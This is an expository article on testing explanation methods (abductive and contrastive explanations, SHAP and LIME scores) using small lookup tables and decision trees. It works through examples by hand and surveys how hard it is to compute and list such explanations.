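# Small decision trees and lookup tables as test cases for explanation methods

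## Small discrete classifiers and the explanations tested on them

A classifier is a function that takes the values of several features describing a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A lending model, for example, takes an applicant's income, debts and employment and returns "approve" or "decline". Developers usually fit such a model to data, and the result is often far too large for anyone to read. Researchers have therefore devised explanation methods, which take a classifier and one of its predictions and return a short account of which features the prediction depends on. Doctors and lenders may act on these accounts, but for a large model the accounts are hard to check, because nobody has the correct one to compare them with.

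A small discrete classifier removes this obstacle. "Discrete" means that each feature takes one of a few separate values, such as yes or no. Three yes/no features allow only eight possible inputs, so anyone can write down the output for each. Nobody needs an explanation method to understand such a model. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The model is useful as a test case because a method's explanations can be checked against the full list of outputs.

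### One function written two ways

Number the features from 1 to m and write $x_i$ for the value of feature i. The values open to a feature form its domain, and all the combinations of values together form the feature space. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use an example with three features, each with domain {0, 1}. The output is 1 when ($x_1$ and $x_2$) or (not $x_1$ and $x_3$). The first feature thus works as a switch between the other two. If $\kappa(\mathbf{x})$ stands for the output on an input $\mathbf{x}$, then

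$$\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} x_2 & \text{if } x_1 = 1, \\ x_3 & \text{if } x_1 = 0. \end{cases}$$ A lookup table (also "tabular representation" or, for yes/no features, "truth table") lists every input with its output:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
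| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A decision tree gives the same function as a series of tests. One starts at the top (the root), follows the branch that matches the input, and stops at an end point (a leaf), which carries the class:

```
x1 = 1?
├── yes: x2 = 1?
│        ├── yes: output 1
│        └── no:  output 0
└── no:  x3 = 1?
         ├── yes: output 1
         └── no:  output 0
```

The formal definitions of explanation below depend only on which output each input gets, so a prediction has the same explanations whether the function is written as a table or a tree. The tree is just shorter, and can be much shorter for functions of many features.

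Features can have more than two values. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) adapts a textbook exercise in which a short list of rules classifies an animal as a dolphin or not. Gills, teeth and beak have two values each and length has three (3, 4 or 5), so the full table has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 rows and can still be read in a minute.

### Explanations that select features

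An instance is one input together with the class that the classifier gives it, written $(\mathbf{v}, c)$. Take the input (1,0,1), whose output is 0. One way to say why the output is 0 is to name some features whose values settle the matter. Here $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ do: with those two values in place the output is 0 whether $x_3$ is 0 or 1. The set {1,2} is therefore a sufficient set for this instance. In general a set S of features is sufficient when every input that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on S gets the class c:

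$$\forall \mathbf{x}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c.$$

Three features have only eight subsets, so one can check them all. For each subset, one finds the inputs that match (1,0,1) on those features and reads their outputs from the lookup table.

| Fixed features | Inputs that agree with (1,0,1) | Their outputs | Sufficient? | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
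| none | all eight | four 0s, four 1s | no | 1/2 |
| {1} | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | no | 1/2 |
| {2} | 000, 001, 100, 101 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no | 1/4 |
| {3} | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | no | 3/4 |
| {1,2} | 100, 101 | 0, 0 | yes | 0 |
| {1,3} | 101, 111 | 0, 1 | no | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 001, 101 | 1, 0 | no | 1/2 |
| {1,2,3} | 101 | 0 | yes | 0 |

Two sets pass, {1,2} and {1,2,3}. The larger one is not much of an explanation, since fixing all the features is sufficient for any prediction of any classifier. Hence the further condition that nothing in the set be superfluous. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped:

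$$S \text{ is sufficient, and for every } t \in S,\ S \setminus \{t\} \text{ is not.}$$

It is enough to try dropping features one at a time, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Some authors call an AXp a "sufficient reason" or "prime-implicant explanation". At (1,0,1) the only AXp is {1,2}, which can be read as the rule "if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, then the output is 0". In the dolphin exercise, Marques-Silva finds the AXp "no gills and length 5" for an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5. Four of the 24 rows have no gills and length 5, and all four have the class "dolphin".

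An AXp answers the question why the classifier gave this class. One may also want to know why it did not give another, or what would have to be different. A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a minimal set Y of features whose values one can change, leaving the rest alone, so that the prediction changes. The condition on Y is

$$\exists \mathbf{x}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c,$$

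and minimality again means that the condition fails as soon as one removes any member of Y. The table of subsets already contains the answer, because changing the features in Y can alter the prediction exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. The sets {2,3} and {1,3} are not sufficient, so changing feature 1 alone is enough, and so is changing feature 2 alone. Fixing {1,2} is sufficient, so changing feature 3 alone achieves nothing. The CXps are {1} and {2}.

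The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. The AXps of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and the CXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its AXps. At (1,0,1), the CXps are {1} and {2}, so the only AXp is {1,2}. The input (1,1,1), with output 1, has two AXps, {1,2} and {2,3}, and its CXps are {2} and {1,3}. Both AXps contain 2, so changing $x_2$ alone changes the output. If $x_2$ stays fixed, $x_1$ and $x_3$ must both change. Algorithms for listing explanations rely heavily on this correspondence.

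A feature is relevant for an instance if it belongs to at least one AXp:

$$i \text{ is relevant} \iff i \in \bigcup \{S : S \text{ is an AXp of } (\mathbf{v}, c)\}.$$

Because of the correspondence, defining relevance with CXps instead of AXps would give the same relevant features. All three features are relevant at (1,1,1), but only features 1 and 2 are relevant at (1,0,1), so feature 3 is irrelevant there. Irrelevance applies to a single instance. The classifier still uses $x_3$ on other inputs, since $x_3$ determines the output whenever $x_1$ is 0.

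Even a decision tree, which people regard as self-explanatory, can have explanations shorter than the rule formed by the tests along the path to a leaf. In the running example, the path for (1,0,1) tests only $x_1$ and $x_2$, which matches the AXp. Marques-Silva gives an example where the two differ, using a published tree for the game of noughts and crosses with five yes/no features. The path for the input (0,0,1,0,1) tests all five features. Yet the output is 1 on every input with $x_3 = 1$ and $x_5 = 1$, and {3,5} is the only AXp, so the other three tests are irrelevant to the prediction.

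### Explanations that score features

AXps and CXps are feature-selection explanations, which means each one is a set of features. The other large family, feature attribution, gives each feature a number meant to show how much it mattered. The comparisons mostly use three tools, two that score features and one that selects them.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME generates altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula usually includes only a handful of features, and each feature's coefficient is its score.

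In *Anchors*, the same three researchers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), turned to explanations that select some of an instance's values. An anchor is an if-then rule built from those values, under which the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability (0.95 in their experiments). The program tries out conditions to add to the rule and estimates from random samples how reliable the rule would be with each one.

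Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method scores each feature by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. In the game SHAP uses, the worth of a set of features is the classifier's expected output once those features are known. The exact SHAP score is the result of computing this definition in full. The SHAP tool is the software package that usually estimates the score from samples.

An anchor is close to a sufficient set, but it only has to guarantee the output with a given probability. Suppose the altered copies of (1,0,1) are drawn uniformly from the whole lookup table. Three of the four inputs with $x_2 = 0$ have output 0, so the rule "if $x_2 = 0$, then 0" would pass at a threshold of 0.75 but fail at 0.95. It is not a sufficient set, because the input (0,0,1) does not have output 0. Scores have no such direct counterpart among the sets, and relating the two takes a calculation.

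Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the conditions that single it out: the shares add up to the payoff, relabelling the players only relabels the shares, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. To use the value for explanation one treats the features as players and decides what a group of features is "worth". The exact SHAP score sets the worth of S to the average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S. With yes/no features and a uniform input distribution, in which every input counts equally, that is

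$$\phi(S) = \frac{1}{2^{\,m-|S|}} \sum_{\mathbf{x}:\ x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S} \kappa(\mathbf{x}).$$

The score of feature i is then a weighted sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of the change that i makes when it joins S:

$$\mathrm{Sv}(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\phi(S \cup \{i\}) - \phi(S)\big],$$

where F is the set of all features. The fraction has a simple meaning. If one fixes the features one after another in a random order, it is the probability that the features in S come before i and all the others come after. With three features the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 when it follows one particular other feature, and 1/3 when it comes last.

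The averages for (1,0,1) are in the last column of the table of subsets, so only subtraction is left. Fixing feature 2 first, for instance, moves the average from 1/2 to 1/4, a change of −1/4. All twelve changes are these:

| Feature | Fixed first (weight 1/3) | Fixed second (weight 1/6 each) | Fixed last (weight 1/3) | Exact SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/4 after feature 2; −1/4 after feature 3 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
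| 2 | −1/4 | −1/2 after feature 1; −1/4 after feature 3 | −1/2 | −3/8 |
| 3 | +1/4 | 0 after feature 1; +1/4 after feature 2 | 0 | +1/8 |

The three scores add up to −1/2, which is the output at this instance (0) minus the average output over all inputs (1/2). The scores always add up to this difference, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, read a large positive score as a strong lean towards class 1 and a large negative score as a strong lean towards class 0. On that reading, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ both push the output towards 0, $x_2$ more strongly than $x_1$, and $x_3 = 1$ pushes it up slightly.

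Feature 3 is therefore irrelevant at this instance but has a score of 1/8. The table of changes shows that it makes a difference only when $x_1$ is not yet fixed, because half of the inputs in the average then have $x_1 = 0$, and $x_3$ decides the output on those inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva state the general fact that adding a feature to a set that is already sufficient does not change the average, so every non-zero contribution to a score comes from sets that are not sufficient. Whether a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature is a fault depends on what one wants importance to mean, and hand-built examples show this more clearly than this one does.

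The score also depends on the distribution over the inputs, and Arenas and colleagues define it for any probability distribution. Suppose that $x_1$ equals 1 in nine inputs out of ten, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ remain even and all three are independent. The score of feature 3 at (1,0,1) drops from 1/8 under the uniform distribution to 1/40, since the inputs on which $x_3$ affects the output are now rare. The AXp is still {1,2}, because sufficiency depends on which inputs are possible, not on how common they are. The definition of worth is also a choice. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that each way of assigning worth to sets of features produces its own Shapley values, so one can keep Shapley's formula and replace the average output with another measure of worth.

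### Why researchers use classifiers this small

The definitions of AXp and CXp refer to all inputs, and a small classifier has few enough inputs to check every one. A lookup table lists them all, so going through the table finds every exception to a rule. Sampling can easily miss rare exceptions. If a rule fails on one input in a thousand, a hundred random inputs will include no exception about nine times out of ten, and the rule will seem to hold for every input.

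Exact scores can be computed for the same reason. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) applied game theory to single predictions. They used sampling because the running time of the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features. With $m$ features, each feature has $2^{m-1}$ sets to join, which is four sets for three features, as in the table of changes, and more than 500 million for thirty. Huang and Marques-Silva observe that the number of sets is no larger than the number of rows in the lookup table, so a computer that can write out the table can usually compute the scores as well. They put the practical limit for a single table at between 30 and 40 yes/no features, depending on the computer. Their exhaustive searches through every possible classifier cover three and four features, because there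 are 256 functions of three yes/no features, 65,536 of four and over four billion of five.

A third advantage is that readers can check the results with pencil and paper. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows a tree with four yes/no features next to its sixteen-row table, then all sixteen subsets of the features with the rows each picks out, and then all 32 terms that make up the four scores. This matters a good deal when the claim is that a very widely used method gives misleading answers, because the usual first reply is that the critics made a mistake in their code.

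Small classifiers also help locate the source of an error. When the SHAP tool returns a strange score for a large model, the tool may have drawn too few samples, or it may have relied on one of the simplifying assumptions that Lundberg and Lee allow for speed, such as independence between features. The score may also be exactly what the definition prescribes, in which case better software would not help. With a lookup table, one can separate these possibilities by computing the exact score. If the tool's score differs from it, the difference comes from the implementation, provided that both scores use the same distribution. Huang and Marques-Silva met this condition by giving the tool data drawn uniformly from the classifier's inputs. The score of 1/8 for feature 3 at (1,0,1) was computed without sampling, so it follows from the definition and cannot be a sampling artefact.

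Designers of explanation methods have used the same kind of test. Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on book and DVD reviews by training decision trees and sparse linear classifiers that use at most 10 features for any one review. That gave them a "gold set" of features for each prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the gold features on average. Lundberg and Lee compared estimates from SHAP and LIME on two decision trees, one that uses all 10 of its features and one that uses only 3 out of 100. These models are larger than an eight-row table, but the researchers also built them so that part of the right answer was known in advance.

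How much such a test proves depends on which features are in the gold set. For a decision tree, "the features it uses" naturally means the features on the path to the leaf, but three of the five features on the path in the noughts-and-crosses tree are irrelevant. A method that returned all five would score perfectly if the gold set were the features on the path, but would return three too many if it were the AXp {3,5}.

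## How every explanation of a table or tree is listed

To check an explanation method against a known answer, a researcher needs the complete list of AXps and CXps for the instance. With a lookup table, the researcher can find them by trying every set of features. With a decision tree, it is quicker to read the CXps off the paths and work out the AXps from them. For larger trees, the second step becomes the bottleneck because a single prediction can have too many AXps to list.

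### Trying every set of features on a table

The procedure that gave the explanations at (1,0,1) tests each of the $2^m$ subsets of the $m$ features for sufficiency against the matching rows. The minimal subsets that pass are the AXps. To find the CXps, it takes the features left out of each failing subset and keeps the minimal groups.

The running example outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ when $x_1$ is 0. At (1,1,1), where the output is 1, the eight tests come out as follows:

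| Fixed features | Outputs of the matching rows | Sufficient? | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | four 0s, four 1s | no | {1,2,3} |
| {1} | 0, 0, 1, 1 | no | {2,3} |
| {2} | 0, 1, 1, 1 | no | {1,3} |
| {3} | 1, 1, 0, 1 | no | {1,2} |
| {1,2} | 1, 1 | yes | {3} |
| {1,3} | 0, 1 | no | {2} |
| {2,3} | 1, 1 | yes | {1} |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | yes | none |

The sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} pass. The last contains the other two, so only {1,2} and {2,3} are AXps. The other five sets fail. Among the sets of features they leave out, {2} and {1,3} are minimal, so these are the CXps.

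The eight tests take 27 row readings in total, which is $3^3$. With $m$ features the count is $3^m$, because in each reading a feature is either fixed, free with value 0, or free with value 1. The table has $2^m$ rows, so each extra feature doubles the table and triples the number of readings. The procedure is polynomial in the size of its input, because the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rows, here roughly the power 1.6. It is still exponential in the number of features. Ten features require 59,049 readings, twenty about 3.5 billion, and thirty about 206 trillion.

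The same table of tests shows which features are relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva check whether adding a feature ever turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. At (1,1,1), adding feature 1 to {2} does this, so feature 1 is relevant. At (1,0,1), adding feature 3 never does, so feature 3 is irrelevant there.

Features with more than two values make the table longer but do not add sets to test. The dolphin exercise has four features and 24 rows, and sixteen tests cover it.

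A faster way to get only the CXps is to go through the rows with a different class and note where each differs from the instance. For (1,1,1), the rows with output 0 are 000, 010, 100 and 101, which differ from it on {1,2,3}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {2}. Discarding every set that contains another leaves {2} and {1,3} again. This method needs only one pass through the table before comparing the sets, and it carries over directly to trees.

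### Reading the contrastive explanations off a tree

A path in a tree stands for all the rows that pass its tests, so one can compare the instance with paths instead of rows. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, describe the procedure:

1. Take each path that ends in a class other than the instance's.
2. Record the features on which the instance fails that path's tests.
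3. Discard every record that contains another record.

In the running example, two paths end in 0. One tests $x_1 = 1$ and then $x_2 = 0$, and (1,1,1) disagrees with it only on feature 2. The other tests $x_1 = 0$ and then $x_3 = 0$, and (1,1,1) disagrees with it on features 1 and 3. The recorded sets are therefore {2} and {1,3}, the same CXps that came from the table.

The minimal records are exactly the CXps. If the recorded features are changed to values that satisfy a path's tests, the new input follows that path and gets its class, so each record gives a change that alters the prediction. Conversely, suppose that changing some set of features Y alters the prediction. The changed input then follows a path to another class. The instance can disagree with that path only on features in Y, since the other features kept their values, so Y contains a record. Each record comes from a leaf of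 another class, so an instance has at most as many CXps as the tree has such leaves.

An AXp must share a feature with every CXp. Here, it must contain feature 2 and either feature 1 or feature 3, so the AXps are {1,2} and {2,3}.

The second of these, {2,3}, includes $x_3$, but the path for the input (1,1,1) tests only $x_1$ and $x_2$. It is still an AXp, because if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, the output is 1 whichever of them $x_1$ selects. Izza and colleagues leave out such explanations when their purpose is to explain a path, because they reveal little about the path's own tests. This restriction is awkward for testing explanation methods, since the result depends on how the tree is drawn. A tree that tests $x_2$ first and $x_3$ second can represent the same function. In that tree, the path for (1,1,1) tests only those two features, so the restricted list contains {2,3} and omits {1,2}.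 The unrestricted list is the same for both trees.

A slightly larger example shows how to build the hitting sets when one cannot see them at a glance. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use a tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four yes/no features: fragrant flowers (1), one or two leaves (2), large flowers (3) and sympodial growth, a growth habit in which new shoots branch from older ones (4). A plant with all four features is a Cattleya. Seven paths lead to "not Cattleya", and comparing the plant with them gives seven records:

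{1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3,4}, {2,4}, {3,4}, {4}.

Only {4}, {1,2} and {1,3} survive the third step. One can now build the hitting sets by taking in one CXp at a time:

- {4} alone requires the set {4}.
- {1,2} then requires feature 1 or feature 2, which gives {1,4} and {2,4}.
- {1,3} already shares feature 1 with {1,4}. The set {2,4} misses it and has to grow, either to {1,2,4} or to {2,3,4}. The first of these contains {1,4}, so one throws it away.

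The AXps are {1,4} and {2,3,4}. The plant's path through the tree tests all four features, so both AXps are shorter than the path.

The comparison of instance and path also works for features with many values. For each feature it tests, a path allows the values that pass all its tests of that feature. The instance disagrees with the path on a feature when its value lies outside the allowed set. Izza and colleagues apply this to a textbook tree with the features texture (1), root (2), surface (3) and colour (4), three of which have three values each. For one instance whose path tests all four, the paths to the other class give the records {3}, {2}, {1,3} and {1}. The record {1,3} can be dropped because it contains {3}. The only minimal hitting set is {1,2,3}, so the test of colour is redundant.

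With such features an AXp can be needlessly narrow, because it fixes each feature at the instance's exact value. In a tree trained on reoffending data, the AXp for a 25-year-old with two prior offences fixes the age at 25, although the same conclusion holds for every age from 18 to 25. Izza and colleagues therefore also define an explanation that keeps the same features but replaces their exact values with the ranges on the path.

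### Why each list determines the other

The examples relied on the duality between AXps and CXps, which has a short proof. Audemard and colleagues credit the result to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva. Izza and colleagues trace it further back to Reiter's work on diagnosis and extend it to explanations that use ranges of values.

The main step is to show that a set S is sufficient exactly when it shares a member with every CXp.

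Suppose first that S shares no feature with some CXp Y. Changing the features in Y can alter the prediction while the features in S stay fixed, so S is not sufficient.

Now suppose S is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with the instance on S but has a different class. The two inputs differ only on features outside S. Changing those features alters the prediction, so they contain a CXp that shares no features with S.

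The sufficient sets are thus the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal sufficient sets, the AXps, are the minimal hitting sets. Conversely, changing the features in a set Y can change the prediction exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. This means that the features outside Y contain no AXp, so every AXp has a member in Y. The CXps are the minimal sets of this kind. The argument does not depend on trees or yes/no features, so it holds for any classifier of the kind considered here.

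A feature therefore belongs to every AXp exactly when it forms a CXp by itself. Feature 2 at (1,1,1) and sympodial growth in the orchid tree are both examples.

### Finding one AXp by dropping features

A user who wants only one explanation doesn't need a list of CXps. One starts with all the features fixed and goes through them in some order. One permanently drops a feature if the remaining fixed features are still sufficient without it, and keeps it otherwise.

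At (1,1,1), going in the order 1, 2, 3:

- Without feature 1, the set {2,3} is still sufficient. Drop feature 1.
- Without feature 2, only {3} is left, and the input (1,0,1) has $x_3 = 1$ and output 0. Keep feature 2.
- Without feature 3, only {2} is left, and the input (0,1,0) has $x_2 = 1$ and output 0. Keep feature 3.

The result is {2,3}. The order 3, 2, 1 would have produced {1,2}. One pass through the features is enough, because a feature that was needed when more features were fixed is still needed when fewer are.

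On a tree, checking whether a set of fixed features is sufficient takes a single traversal from the root. The traversal follows the instance's branch at each test of a fixed feature and all branches at each test of a free feature. If it reaches a leaf of another class, the fixed features are not sufficient. The total work for all the checks is at most proportional to the number of features times the size of the tree.

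The drawback of this method is that the order of the features determines which AXp it finds. A program can find several AXps by trying several orders, but this doesn't show whether it has found them all.

Finding even a single AXp can be hard for other simple-looking models, such as decision lists. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the class. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that this task is NP-hard for decision lists. A polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and computer scientists generally expect that no such method exists.

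The difficulty arises because a late rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show how to encode as a rule list any logical formula made up of clauses, which are conditions of the form "at least one of these holds". For each clause, they write a rule that assigns the class "minus" when the clause is violated, and they end the list with the default class "plus". Some input then gets "plus" exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Deciding whether it can is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a standard example of a hard problem in NP. A tree avoids the difficulty because each path contains every condition an input must meet to reach the leaf.

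### Alternating between the two kinds with a solver

If a program cannot list the CXps first, it can use a SAT solver to collect both kinds of explanation together. A SAT solver takes a set of clauses and either finds an assignment that satisfies them all or determines that none exists. SAT solvers are slow in the worst case, but Marques-Silva notes that modern ones routinely decide formulas with millions of variables.

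For this purpose the solver has one yes/no variable per feature, which records whether the feature is fixed. The program then repeats the following steps:

1. Ask the solver for a set of features that satisfies all the clauses so far.
2. If the set is sufficient, drop features from it until an AXp remains. Add a clause that forbids fixing all of that AXp's features together again.
3. If the set is not sufficient, take the features outside it, which can change the prediction, and drop features from those until a CXp remains. Add a clause that requires at least one of its features to be fixed from now on.
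4. Stop when the solver reports that no set satisfies the clauses.

At (1,1,1) a run might go like this:

| Set from the solver | Sufficient? | Explanation found | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | CXp {2} | fix 2 |
| {2} | no | CXp {1,3} | fix 1 or 3 |
| {1,2} | yes | AXp {1,2} | do not fix both 1 and 2 |
| {2,3} | yes | AXp {2,3} | do not fix both 2 and 3 |
| no set left | | | |

The first clause requires feature 2. The last two then rule out features 1 and 3, but the second requires one of them, so the run ends. A set that satisfies the clauses contains no AXp already on the list, and the features outside it contain no CXp already on the list, so the explanation each round finds by dropping features is always new. Izza and colleagues point out that the method needs one solver call per explanation if finding a single AXp and a single CXp takes polynomial time, as it does for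 trees. For decision lists, the sufficiency tests also need a solver, but Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that a complete listing was feasible for most of the decision lists they took from practical settings.

For a tree, one can give the solver the clauses for all the CXps at the start. Each set it returns is then sufficient, so the run produces only AXps.

### How many AXps a tree can have

The number of CXps is always less than the number of leaves, but the number of AXps has no such bound. Audemard and colleagues show this with a family of trees in which every branch has the same length, every test uses a different feature, and each of the lowest tests leads to one leaf with output 0 and one with output 1. The running example is the tree in this family with two levels of tests.

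Take an instance on which both subtrees below the root would give the same class, and suppose that each subtree taken alone has $a$ AXps. There are two ways to guarantee the prediction for the whole tree. One can fix the root's feature together with an AXp of the subtree it leads to, which gives $a$ possibilities. Or one can leave the root's feature free and fix an AXp in each subtree, which gives $a^2$ possibilities. If the subtrees agree in this way at every level, the number of AXps for a tree with $d$ levels satisfies

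$$a_1 = 1, \qquad a_{d+1} = a_d^2 + a_d.$$

The sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The last number is for a tree with six levels, 63 features and 64 leaves, where the same instance has at most 32 CXps.

Audemard and colleagues state their lower bound for every instance of such a tree, which is too strong. In the running example the bound is two AXps, but the instance (1,0,1) has only one. On that input the subtree with $x_2$ gives 0 and the subtree with $x_3$ gives 1, so every AXp must include $x_1$. The growth does occur for instances on which the subtrees agree, and one such instance per tree is enough to rule out any method that always lists all AXps in polynomial time.

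Keeping only the smallest AXps can still leave exponentially many. Audemard and colleagues also describe a comb-shaped tree with $2k-1$ features, in which each test along the spine has a single further test on its side branch. For the instance with all features equal to 1, an AXp can fix either the spine feature or the side feature at each spine test except the last. This gives $2^{k-1}$ AXps, all with exactly $k$ members. A tree with 21 features therefore has 1,024.

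A long list takes a long time to print, so it is fairer to measure the running time against the length of the list. An algorithm is output-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in the combined size of the input and the output. De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, give evidence that no such algorithm exists for listing the AXps of a tree. They prove that one would yield an output-polynomial algorithm for listing the minimal hitting sets of any collection of sets, and whether that exists was a long-standing open question when they wrote. The best guarantee they cite for trees is quasi-polynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. According to Izza and colleagues, methods that call a SAT solver tend to be faster in practice than the algorithms with this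 guarantee, although their worst case is worse.

De Colnet and Marquis found that, by this measure, listing every minimal rule that guarantees output 1 is easier for all inputs at once than for a single instance. The list for all inputs can be built from the leaves upwards, and the list for a tree is always at least as long as the list for either of its subtrees, so the intermediate work is never out of proportion to the final output. For a single instance, the list can shrink on the way up, so an algorithm may spend a long time on intermediate lists and end up with a short result.

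### Finding a smallest AXp

Dropping features one at a time produces an AXp, but another AXp may have fewer features. In the orchid tree, trying to drop features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 produces {2,3,4} and misses the smaller {1,4}. Finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard even for trees, a result that Audemard and colleagues take from Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux.

The hardness matters less when a very short explanation exists. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) gives the obvious procedure of testing every set of at most $k$ features for sufficiency. The number of sets grows like the number of features to the power $k$. With 100 features, $k = 3$ gives 166,751 sets, which a computer can test quickly, but $k = 10$ gives too many to test. Longer explanations can be found with a variant of a SAT solver that must satisfy some clauses and satisfies as many of the others as it can.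 The compulsory clauses require the explanation to include at least one feature from each CXp, and each optional clause is satisfied by leaving out one feature.

FOIL is a query language based on first-order logic in which a user might ask for such an explanation. *ExplAIner* (2026) proves that no FOIL query defines the smallest AXps of a decision tree. The proof uses trees with an instance that has exactly two AXps, one with $n$ features and one with $p$. Finding the smaller one requires comparing $n$ with $p$, and no single FOIL formula does this correctly for all such trees.

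### Deciding which features are relevant

Many tests of importance scores require only a list of the relevant features, which is easy to compute for a tree even when there are too many AXps to list. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some CXp, so one can list the CXps and collect the features in them. Audemard and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that takes this approach. It also finds the features that belong to every AXp, which they call necessary.

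Relevance is harder to decide for other classifiers because of how it is defined. Feature $i$ is relevant if some sufficient set $S$ is no longer sufficient once $i$ is removed. Any AXp inside such an $S$ must contain $i$, because otherwise $S$ would still be sufficient without $i$. A direct search therefore has to look for a suitable $S$ and, for each candidate, check all the inputs that agree with the instance on $S$.

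With an arbitrary classifier, both layers can take a lot of computation. Huang and Marques-Silva report that the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which means it is among the hardest problems at that level. Problems at this level involve deciding whether something exists that passes a test over all cases. A SAT solver handles only one layer at a time.

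d-DNNF circuits are an intermediate case. They compute a function with "and" and "or" gates under two restrictions: the inputs of an "and" gate must depend on separate features, and no two inputs of an "or" gate may be true at the same time. Every decision tree with yes/no features converts easily into such a circuit. The restrictions let a program count the function's inputs that give output 1 by adding and multiplying from the bottom of the circuit up, so it can check a given S quickly. The program must still search for S, and deciding relevance is NP-complete, so it is about as hard as SAT. A tree doesn't require this search because its paths give the CXps directly.

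Researchers on logical abduction, the older problem of finding hypotheses that would account for an observation, have also looked for summaries that take less computation than a full list of explanations. In *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2025) study "facets", the hypotheses that occur in some explanations but not in all. For a tree, the features that are relevant but not necessary correspond to facets.

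### Redundant tests in published and trained trees

Izza and colleagues measured how often a tree's paths are redundant, meaning that at least one feature can be dropped from the path and the rest still guarantee the prediction. Different trees can compute the same function, as in the running example, but for some functions every tree has a redundant path. One such function outputs 1 when at least one of $m$ features is 1. Whichever feature the root tests, a value of 1 determines the output and a value of 0 leaves the same function on the remaining features, so the tree must be a chain. An input in which only the last feature on the chain equals 1 goes through all $m$ tests, although that one feature is enough to guarantee the output.

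Real trees show the same effect, though its size varies widely. Izza and colleagues trained trees of at most six levels with Interpretable AI, a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees. The share of redundant paths was 86 per cent on a data set about cars, 80 per cent on one about mushrooms, 33 per cent on the "adult" data set, 5 per cent on a banking data set and 1 per cent on one about letters. They also found that between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths were redundant in published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small and accurate. On larger data sets, some paths had more than seven redundant features for each feature in the AXp.

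A gold set that includes every feature on the path would therefore be wrong for most paths of the car tree. This can be corrected quickly, since dropping features from a path took negligible time in these experiments.

### Explanation counts on real trees

Audemard and colleagues counted explanations on 90 public data sets. They trained ten trees per data set with a standard algorithm and no depth limit, and drew up to 100 test instances per tree. When there were too many AXps to list, they built a formula whose solutions correspond one to one with the AXps, converted it into a d-DNNF circuit and counted the circuit's solutions. The medians and maxima below are over instances.

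| Data set | Yes/no features in the tree (average) | AXps, median | AXps, maximum | CXps, median | CXps, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 46 | 16 | 444 | 13 | 33 |
| contraceptive | 89 | 20.5 | 4,272 | 21 | 52 |
| recidivism | 148 | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 54 | 145 |
| spambase | 265 | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 | 50 | 107 |
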